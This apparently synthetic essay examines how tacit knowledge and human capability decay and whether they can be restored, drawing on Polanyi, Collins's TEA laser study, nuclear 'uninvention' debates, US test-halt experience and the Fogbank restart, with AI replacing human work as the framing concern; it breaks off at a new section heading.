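# Loss of Tacit Knowledge and Human Capability as AI Takes Over Work, and Whether It Can Be Reversed

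## What is tacit knowledge, and what would make its loss irreversible?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has put into words, diagrams or code, and that perhaps nobody could. People usually learn it by working beside someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge is recorded in books, drawings and software, so anyone can copy it without its author. Most skilled work needs both. When people stop doing a kind of work, or hand it to machines, the records remain, but the tacit knowledge lasts only as long as someone remembers it and can still pass it on. Sociologists of science and researchers studying nuclear disarmament have long asked how quickly tacit knowledge disappears and whether it can be recovered. AI has given these questions new practical importance because it can now do much of the work on which people used to learn.

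### Knowing and telling

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began with the example of a cyclist, who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and can ride perfectly well with a completely mistaken theory of it. Recognising people is similar. The British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but Polanyi remarked that the result could only serve as one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Polanyi later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

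According to Polanyi, a skilled person attends to one thing by relying on many others. A batter relies on the bat while watching the ball, and loses the stroke by looking at the bat instead. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, which Polanyi thought could help in training. But someone who has learned every movement still has to find the knack of combining them, and an instructor's words always leave out something the pupil has to discover by trying. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have learned at the bedside to apply it. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) worry that AI may now erode the entry-level jobs in which people learn this way.

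Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has long studied scientists at work, came to think that the term "tacit knowledge" conflated three different things. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls them relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping it secret or doesn't realize that anyone else needs it. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry imagines a doctor who is running late and doesn't notice that the patient is annoyed about it, though the patient could have told him. This kind of knowledge can be written down, at least a bit at a time.

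Somatic tacit knowledge depends on how human bodies and brains work. One example is balancing on a bicycle. Another is Henry's patient who cannot say when a rash began, because people do not feel small changes in skin temperature or blood antibodies. A machine could measure both, and the measurements might yield an equation that predicts the rash. Collins therefore thinks people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit, although learning an equation for balance will not enable a beginner to ride.

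Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Riding in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect, and judging whether a doctor has been kind requires a sense of what the community counts as kindness in a doctor. Collins also discusses a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf can fall short and still count as good comes from the people who eat bread. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that some genius might do it tomorrow.

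The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to the learner. They are also a poorer guide to what machines can do than readers in 2011 supposed. Henry thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably spot a rash that kept changing its shape and place. That now looks wrong, because programs trained on examples pick up patterns that nobody ever wrote down as rules. But this doesn't mean that anyone has made the knowledge explicit. A program may learn a skill from a practitioner who cannot explain it, and if people cannot easily read the program's workings, the next human learner has no better instructions than before.

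### The TEA laser

Collins's classification grew out of fieldwork begun about forty years earlier. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists as they tried to copy a new device, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser. Laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at higher pressure an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short electrical pulses across the line of the beam. It announced the laser early in 1970, after two years of secrecy. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler design once could build another in a few days.

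In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. Later interviews covered the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The case suited the purpose because nobody could dispute whether a laboratory's laser worked, and that showed whether the know-how had arrived.

None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Even a visit was often not enough, and people went home, built a laser that failed, and called or travelled again.

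The papers failed partly because the scientists who wrote them held things back. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always gives enough to prove the feat but never enough to let a rival repeat it, and British laboratories competing for the same grants would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. The papers also failed because even people with working lasers did not know which features made them work. Collins gave a simple example fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode. The lead was then too long and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high, so the laser would not fire. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built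 one too.

Laboratories could also pass on requirements that were unnecessary. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

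Collins's study covered only seven laboratories and a very young technology. He did not claim that written sources could never suffice. A British defence laboratory and a French one had built the more advanced design within six months of Origin, so reinvention was clearly possible for people with the right background. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university group set out to build from it, though they began by telephoning the authors. Much later, Collins also decided that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but hadn't been. This makes the study weaker evidence that laser-building is beyond words, but it is still good evidence that experts don't know what to include when they write things down.

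This second point may be the more serious one for the loss of knowledge. Relational knowledge is easy to recover while someone who has it can still be asked. Once everyone who built the device has died, a reader of the archive who runs into the capacitor problem has no laboratory to visit and has to solve it by trial and error. The thesis that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" starts from this possibility.

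### What a capability needs besides skill

Over time, some skill moves into equipment. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by the historian of technology Michael Aaron Dennis, describes how this happened with the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. Each laboratory once relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work, but laboratories now buy a machine. The same happened with cyclotrons, the early particle accelerators. In the 1930s, physicists who had read all the published papers often could not get one running without a former student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Today, companies sell accelerators to industry. Biologists can lose the technician's skill without harm as long as the manufacturer stays in business and its staff and suppliers know what they are doing, a dependence the biologists do not see.

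A capability is the power to produce a result, and skill is one part of it. The other parts are the tools and plant, their suppliers, and the organisation that coordinates all of these with the people. Dennis's list of what a country needs for a first nuclear weapon includes physicists and chemists, but also enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. Nick Ritchie, who studies nuclear politics at the University of York, sorts such requirements into four groups in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The groups are materials, competencies, institutions and "meanings", which are the shared beliefs that make people think an activity is worth the trouble.

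Each part can decay while the others look healthy. In the 1990s the United States still had thousands of warheads and the laboratories that had designed them. But as Ritchie recounts, senior officials lost interest after the Cold War, the armed services offered no dedicated nuclear career, and the Defense Department merged or abolished the posts responsible for nuclear policy. By the end of the decade critics complained that the department no longer had a single centre of expertise on nuclear policy. The government eventually intervened, and it could reverse the decline because most of the parts were still there.

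Ritchie borrows two terms for this from the sociologist Zahar Koretsky. In weak decline, a society stops making or using a technology but keeps everything else in place, so it can be straightforward to start again. In strong decline, the parts are gone because the materials no longer exist or the people who had the skills have left or died, and what remains no longer fits together. In between, parts may lie dormant, or other industries may absorb them.

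### Irreversibility by degree

Hardly any loss of capability is irreversible in the dictionary sense that nobody can undo it, because people developed the capability once and could presumably do so again. Writers on nuclear disarmament met this problem early, since governments had promised each other "irreversible" disarmament without defining it. The most useful answer came from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on treaty verification. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) proposed asking how costly and difficult reversal would be, rather than whether it is possible. It set out a scale of five levels, each of which adds something to the one before.

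| Level | What the state gives up | What rearming would then take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its assembled warheads, and the production of material for new ones | Putting stored parts back together |
| 2 | Also the fissile cores of the warheads | Making new cores from stockpiled material |
| 3 | Also all stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, with inspectors at the remaining plants | Producing new material under inspection, or secretly |
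| 4 | Also the plants that can produce such material | Building a plant first |
| 5 | Also every other nuclear facility, reactors included | Rebuilding a nuclear industry |

Cliff and colleagues estimated that an imaginary country with ten bombs would need "perhaps a decade or more" to rearm from the top level. The measures North Korea accepted at its Yongbyon site aimed to delay a restart by only about a year. VCDNP's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from a research centre in Vienna, has since estimated how hard each of nine disarmament steps would be to reverse.

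Every rung in the table is something a government decides to do to material or buildings. Cliff and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate influence, and accept that the "artisanal skills" of weapons machinists would wear away over decades if nobody trained successors. A government can shred documents, but it cannot erase what people know without gross abuses, so it has to wait for them to retire and die. The tacit part of a capability therefore becomes harder to restore over time without anyone deciding that it should. This helps people who want disarmament to last, but it is a hazard in most other fields.

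Some critics dislike the term "irreversibility" altogether. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". Ritchie largely agrees about the strong sense, and adopts a distinction between "total" and "adequate" irreversibility that an international working group on disarmament drew in 2018. Total irreversibility would be a permanent guarantee, which no process can deliver, because a state that wants nuclear weapons regardless of time and cost will probably get them. Adequate irreversibility means that reversal has become hard enough for the purpose at hand. This seems the right reply, although it leaves open how hard is enough.

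Ritchie also separates capacity, which is the expertise, materials and infrastructure needed for reversal, from intent, which is the political wish to reverse. Intent can fade too. Ritchie observes that Britain could in theory bring back slavery, but that the necessary change in outlook is hard to imagine. A society might lose either the means to resume some kind of work or the interest in doing so, while keeping the other.

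Restoration time, *T*(*e*), is how long it would take to regain a lost capability at a given level of effort, *e*. If a society can rebuild the missing parts at the same time, *T* is roughly the time that the slowest part takes. If one part has to wait for another, as a warhead assembly plant has to wait for material to put in the warheads, their times add up. More effort generally shortens *T*, but training people takes a minimum time that money does not easily reduce. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and doubling the budget probably would not have halved that time.

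A loss is practically irreversible when the capability could come back in principle, but not with the time, resources and will available. In the same notation, this means that *T*(*e*) is longer than the time available for every level of effort that the society is able and willing to make. Capacity largely determines the shape of *T*, and intent helps determine how much effort people will make. The same loss may be reversible for some purposes and irreversible for others. For example, a country can wait ten years for an industry it would like to have back but does not urgently need, but not if an emergency means it needs that industry within two years.

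### Postponing a decision about AI

AI succession means humanity handing its leading role in shaping the future to AI systems, or being replaced by them. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps while it works out what it should want. Someone who hopes for such a period need not object to AI doing a lot of work in the meantime, as long as people could take the work back if they later decided against succession.

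That proviso has a parallel in the disarmament debate, where the goal is to give up a capability rather than keep it. Cliff and colleagues recount an argument by the writer Jonathan Schell that states would give up their weapons more safely if they could rebuild them, and should therefore keep trained workers and production plants ready. The analysts George Perkovich and James Acton doubted that this would last, because weapons establishments already had trouble recruiting and keeping skilled people while they still had weapons to look after. People who let AI do their work and count on being able to resume it would also have to maintain their ability to do so. If they neglected it, their restoration time would lengthen whether or not anyone had chosen succession.

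## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Most writers on nuclear weapons take it for granted that nobody can uninvent them. One group of American defence scholars compared their discovery to the discovery of fire, which nobody can take back. In 1995 two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued that this was largely wrong. Their journal article reappeared a year later in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), and they summarised it for newspaper readers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

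They accepted that the physics would survive in textbooks, short of a social catastrophe. But they thought designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge. If all such work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people who had this knowledge would die without passing it on. Anyone who then found the old drawings would have to reinvent the weapon instead of copying it, which is what "uninvention" means. People could still build one eventually, but it might take about as much effort as the first time.

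Nobody has tested this directly, because no country with a large, long-established arsenal has given it up and then tried to rebuild it. MacKenzie and Spinardi relied on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of how other countries got the bomb.

### From 43 people to 3,000

In 1942 the physicists closest to the atomic bomb project expected designing the bomb to be a small job. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the new Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn John Manley drew up plans for a laboratory of 43 people, including five secretaries. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because he thought the design would be easy once factories had produced the nuclear material. Less than three years later, Los Alamos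 had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute most of the rest to practical work that the physicists had not foreseen. The scientists had assumed they could buy one important part from the military, but had to design and test it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. Their early work on one central problem, which was in fluid dynamics rather than nuclear physics, was too formal and mathematical. They got most of their intuitive grasp of it by talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced specialist in the British delegation.

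This history shows that knowing nuclear physics was not enough to build a bomb. It is less clear that the missing knowledge was tacit, since the physicists might have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this possibility and think the historical evidence is against it, but they admit that historians had not been investigating the question. The episode does show that some of the best physicists in the world badly underestimated how much work it would take to turn their idea into a working device. People who use archives to judge how hard it would be to restore a lost capability could make the same mistake.

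### What the designers could not write down

By the late 1980s, American weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world. MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted to know whether these had made human judgement unnecessary. They interviewed nearly fifty people, most of them current or retired staff of Los Alamos and of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, and discussed only unclassified matters.

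The designers insisted that it had not. One said that the programs explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in a test came within 25 per cent of it. They therefore relied on a feel for which parts of a program to trust, and for how a weapon would respond to age, temperature or variations in manufacture. One had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

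New designers learned this judgement by working beside senior ones. They took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained; Dennis also gives the figure of ten. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy, divided between the two laboratories. The judgement was also partly collective, because no design went into production until other designers had reviewed it at length. A designer at Livermore told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the testing schedule.

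Workers in the production plants also relied on unwritten knowledge. According to one account that MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, the documents were never exact enough to guarantee that someone could repeat the work, and workers learned to fill the gaps. When parts picked up small nicks and scratches, the plants reported them to the laboratories, where designers decided whether they mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. So even making another weapon to the same design required somebody to judge whether the new one was really the same. The Americans met this difficulty again when they tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank.

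The designers had a motive for saying this. The laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, and if good judgement depended on testing, a ban would put the arsenal at risk. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This largely answers the charge of bias. But nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that much of the physics of nuclear weapons is "quite forgiving", so simpler weapons may need much less judgement.

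### Copying the bomb

If drawings and descriptions were enough, countries that had them should have built their first weapon much faster than the United States did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates below. Those for Israel are guesses, and Israel and South Africa are dated by their first weapon because neither is known to have tested one.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
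|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No |
| Israel | about 1957 | about 1968 | about 11 | Not known |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Not known |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Not known |

Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the American device. Soviet designers were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. Stalin gave the work the highest priority, and it still took four years. When Yuli Khariton, the head of the design team, asked for 70 people, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists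 and engineers "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

Britain had papers to work from, and more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. Some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain the laborious work done there. In November 1944 planners expected a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The members of the mission could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part of the project and often did not know how to make what they could describe. The device Britain eventually tested differed from the one it had set out to copy.

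More recent programmes had similar trouble. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, but that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly said that having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq had plenty of money, published research and imported equipment, but had not built a weapon by the 1991 Gulf War, some fifteen years after its programme seems to have begun. One assessment called the lack of skilled people its critical weakness, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

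The number of years in the table is weak evidence for any of this, because every country on the list also had to produce nuclear material, which usually took far more money and staff than designing the weapon. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war, and other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled people. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design takes by itself. Khariton's remark about repeating the experiments and the British veterans' patchy knowledge are better evidence because they concern designing and making the weapon itself.

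The hydrogen bomb also fits the argument less well. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear test. China took three years, the Soviet Union four and Britain five. Only France took longer than the United States, at eight years. Tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones.

### First tests and paper designs

The record of first nuclear tests counts against the view that the skill of designing the weapons passes only from person to person. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish in 1995, every country's first test had worked, including those of the Soviet Union, France and China, which had no extended contact with designers from an earlier successful programme. The clearest exception came later, when North Korea's first test, in 2006, released much less energy than expected. Caution seems to have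 helped more than closeness to experts. Livermore could consult the records of Los Alamos and still had three disappointing tests in 1953 and 1954 before its first success in March 1955. It had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos in its first designs.

One reason for the high success rate is that nuclear material was so expensive that no government wanted to waste it on a failure. The programmes spent years testing parts before they risked a complete device. Tacit knowledge could therefore still have been important, if a determined state can recreate it without a teacher. In that case, losing the knowledge would make rearmament slower and more expensive but would not prevent it.

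The Nth Country Experiment casts doubt on the idea that even a basic nuclear weapon design takes a long apprenticeship. Between 1964 and 1967, Livermore asked a few physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They produced a design that experienced staff thought credible. However, they built nothing. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and specialists at the laboratory told them what the result would probably have been. A country working from old archives would have no such specialists to ask, and it would also have to manufacture the parts.

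MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that somebody in a hurry might make do with a crude device. The well-documented programmes all wanted arsenals of reliable, advanced weapons, so their histories may exaggerate what a single crude one requires. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could build one if it obtained the nuclear material. In a later, more cautious analysis, Taylor and his co-authors said the group would need people with experience in several fields. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say nothing in their research rules out the possibility that such a group could succeed.

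They also acknowledged that anyone trying to rebuild the bomb would have some help even if every weapons laboratory had closed. People would remember that the bomb was possible, which had been in serious doubt before 1945. Until Britain succeeded, France had been inclined to think that only a superpower could build one. The civil nuclear industry and makers of conventional weapons would keep some relevant skills in use.

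After these concessions, MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process down. A country that tried to rearm after a long break would need time and great effort, and other countries might notice before it succeeded. They still thought the world would have to control nuclear material and persuade governments that they were safer without the weapons. This version of the argument seems to hold despite the objections, except perhaps where somebody can buy the material and is content with a crude weapon.

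### Who would have to stop work?

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi in 2007 that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, of which design is only one. Sims added that this knowledge had changed form since the United States stopped testing, rather than simply being lost. Sims accepted that uninvention could happen within a generation or two, but only if the whole complex of laboratories and plants closed. This leaves MacKenzie and Spinardi's timescale roughly unchanged but makes the condition much harder to meet, because a government that ends one activity usually keeps others going.

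The change of form that Sims had in mind came with stockpile stewardship, the American programme for keeping existing warheads reliable without nuclear explosions. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, described how the programme started. During the 1980s Livermore insisted that it could not vouch for ageing weapons without testing them. At a meeting in May 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, made the directors of the weapons laboratories debate three physicists who favoured a test ban. The meeting went badly for the directors, and on the second afternoon one of them volunteered that the laboratories could manage without tests if they got the same resources as before. The new programme paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and other experimental facilities. It initially cost $4.5 billion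 a year, rising to more than $8 billion by 2015.

Livermore reversed its position within a decade, which makes the earlier testimony about the need for tests look weaker, although the laboratory had as strong an interest in the new position as in the old one.

Gusterson also described how designers learned their trade through nuclear tests, in which "people were tested as much as weapons". Stewardship has given the laboratory other ways to train newcomers and decide whose judgement to trust. In a 2005 essay, Gusterson distinguished three generations of designers. The founders worked the subject out as they went along. Their successors learned by refining designs through repeated tests, with smaller and smaller gains. The third generation has had to learn mainly from simulations and from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. A senior designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced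 designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver who is wrongly convinced that his judgement is excellent.

There was also a dispute about whether the laboratories should rely on this kind of judgement at all. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the three physicists at O'Leary's meeting, had wanted the United States to replace old warheads with identical copies of designs that had passed their tests. Under stewardship, the laboratories have instead changed the weapons when refurbishing them, and their scientists vouch for the result. Kidder's plan would have depended less on the designers' judgement and more on the plants' ability to make exact copies, which MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence about production suggests is hard when materials, suppliers and workers have all changed.

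The US nuclear weapons plants were in poor shape. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratories' weapons work, estimates that the complex lost about a third of its weapons designers and closed about 80 per cent of its production facilities between 1989 and 1994. Ritchie reports that when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed, the government had little choice but to stop making its newest submarine warhead, and officials estimated that moving the plant's capabilities elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Ritchie also reports that a safety problem stopped the processing of uranium parts at another plant in 1994, and that it did not restart until late in the decade. Congress set up a series of inquiries into the loss of expertise.

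Ritchie adopts the idea, from Sims and his co-author Christopher Henke, that stewardship was a repair job. The government had to rebuild equipment, reorganise institutions and give their staff a convincing reason to carry on. It spent many billions of dollars largely to keep a set of old weapons as they were. Ritchie's account therefore supports Sims on the main point, but it also shows that a weapons complex does not have to close all at once. If the government had cared less, weak decline could have turned into strong decline.

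### Three decades without a test

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. The halt is a natural experiment in what happens when a group of experts can no longer do the work through which they learned and proved themselves. It is an imperfect test of whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented, because the laboratories kept their buildings, most of their specialties and a great deal of money.

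The halt came into question in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does such testing, and already does it all the time in various ways. The energy secretary then explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, announced an experiment at the Nevada test site that used chemical explosives.

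An earlier, shorter halt in testing lasted from 1958 to 1961. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people at the laboratories came to trust their computer programs more during those years, particularly as senior colleagues left. One recalled that they began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. The specialists had become more confident but no more accurate, and they discovered this only because they could test again. Today's programs are far better, and the specialists believe they understand the particular problem they missed then. But if they are now missing a different problem, they can't discover it through a nuclear test.

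The National Ignition Facility, the giant laser at Livermore, is a newer example. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that the laser's shots were producing less energy than simulations had predicted. The facility's director had expected it to achieve ignition, meaning more energy out than the laser put in, by late 2012, but it did not do so until December 2022. This supports the older designers' distrust of computer predictions. It also supports the case for stewardship, because the experiments exposed the error and the scientists eventually overcame it.

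Training a weapons designer takes about as long as it used to. In an issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine on preserving knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026), the physicist Leslie Sherrill says that people in weapons design physics need five to ten years to become truly productive, which is close to what designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi more than thirty years earlier. The laboratory also runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 students at a time, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. Formal teaching and much better computers have evidently not shortened the apprenticeship much, and the lack of nuclear tests has not clearly lengthened it. The comparison is rough because "productive" may now mean something different. In the 1980s, designers' predictions were eventually checked against nuclear tests, whereas senior designers now have to judge newcomers by other means.

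Knowledge of how to carry out a test has survived less well. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, told the laboratory's magazine that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". He said people had been too busy with the tests to record what they were doing. Los Alamos now films its experts before they retire and has an AI tool that searches its classified documents, but neither can recover knowledge that nobody recorded at the time.

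The government had intended to keep the ability to test. Ritchie describes a 1993 presidential directive that required the Department of Energy to be able to conduct an underground test within two to three years. Staff practised the procedures, and the test site kept a list of retirees it could call back. In 2017 the department set three targets: 6 to 10 months for a simple test with some of the usual rules waived, 24 to 36 months for a test with full instruments, and 60 months for a test that would help develop a new capability.

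Outside experts have doubted whether it could meet them. A 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory found that the test teams had long since dispersed and that most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It quoted John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who wrote in 2016 that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Geoffrey Steeves, an Air Force officer, listed fifteen specialties that an underground test requires, including drilling and nuclear chemistry, and argued that the country no longer has the expertise to combine them.

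Hopkins and the department may not disagree, because the department's shortest target is for an explosion with few measurements, while Hopkins was thinking of the whole testing process. Restoration time depends on how much of the old capability people want back, as it does with crude and advanced weapons. Nobody has checked either estimate by trying.

These findings fit Sims's reply better than they fit a general decline. Designers could no longer test weapons, but they kept designing, checking and arguing about them, and they could still train successors. The test crews had exercises and smaller underground experiments, but nothing that used all of their skills together, and many of those skills are gone. So a capability can lose one specialty within a single career while a related one survives. Even a small interruption can take a long time to reverse. In September 2025 Los Alamos resumed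 a kind of plutonium experiment that one of its facilities had last done in 2007, and one of the lead scientists had been working on the new series since 2016. The laboratory does not say how much of that time was spent recovering know-how and how much was due to funding, safety rules or new equipment.

Some people think nuclear tests would still teach the laboratories things they cannot learn otherwise. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. They are assuming that explosions still provide knowledge those countries cannot easily get from simulations and published research.

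The halt in testing has lasted about as long as a career, though not yet the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. A designer who joined at 26 and had completed ten years of training when testing stopped would be about 70 in 2026. Los Alamos is now working on the W93, which it describes as the country's first new warhead in nearly thirty years. Dominic Simone, an engineer who joined the laboratory about two years ago and had never worked on weapon design, says that the team is "in many ways, working in uncharted territory". In the mid-1990s a senior figure at Los Alamos imagined an inspection team, twenty years later, noticing that a stored weapon had changed in appearance and calling the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe and would still work. The laboratory can still answer such a question, but the answer increasingly has to come from people who have never taken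 part in a nuclear test.

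## What happened when industries tried to restart production they had stopped?

American weapons designers kept their skills after nuclear testing ended largely because they never stopped designing. Factories more often stop altogether. When orders end, the owner usually clears the building, and anyone who wants the product again fifteen years later has to find out how much of the capability is left. Four cases are reasonably well documented in public sources: a secret material for American nuclear warheads, the main engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket, a class of British submarines, and a pair of nuclear reactors in Georgia. The rocket engine never went back into production, but engineers closely studied what restarting production would require.

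### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on its Trident submarines. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In 2000 NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, began a programme to extend the W76's life by 20 to 30 years, which required new Fogbank. The fullest account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

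The government had closed the Fogbank production line in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a pilot plant, which could make small amounts for tests. According to GAO, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The agency listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would experiment in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

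The new plant was due to open in March 2005 but opened about a year late, which cut the relearning period in half. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, so its builders also had little recent practice. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about which safety rules applied. Late in the project, NNSA chose stricter rules, and the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction and could only complain to headquarters.

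Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It resumed in 2004, though staff did less than they had planned. They still learned that certain techniques had a large effect on product quality.

NNSA had dropped the idea of a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 because it was confident that it could make the material, having done so before. Los Alamos's computer models also could not show conclusively that a different material would behave the same way, and the Navy preferred one that had worked in nuclear tests. The halt in testing made the lost production knowledge more important, because the laboratory could not try a substitute in a nuclear explosion and so had more need to copy the old material.

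In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all the laboratories and plants involved, but it still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby. Part of the standby money was for maintaining the technicians' skills, which might otherwise have declined while they had nothing to assemble.

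Restoring production took roughly two years. The plant opened around the spring of 2006, and NNSA says it was producing good Fogbank by the spring of 2008. The agency had originally allowed two years, so it seems to have judged the difficulty of relearning quite well but then failed to protect the time it had set aside. The match makes its estimate look a little better than it was, because more effort went into the work under Code Blue than anyone had originally planned.

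### Had anyone forgotten the recipe?

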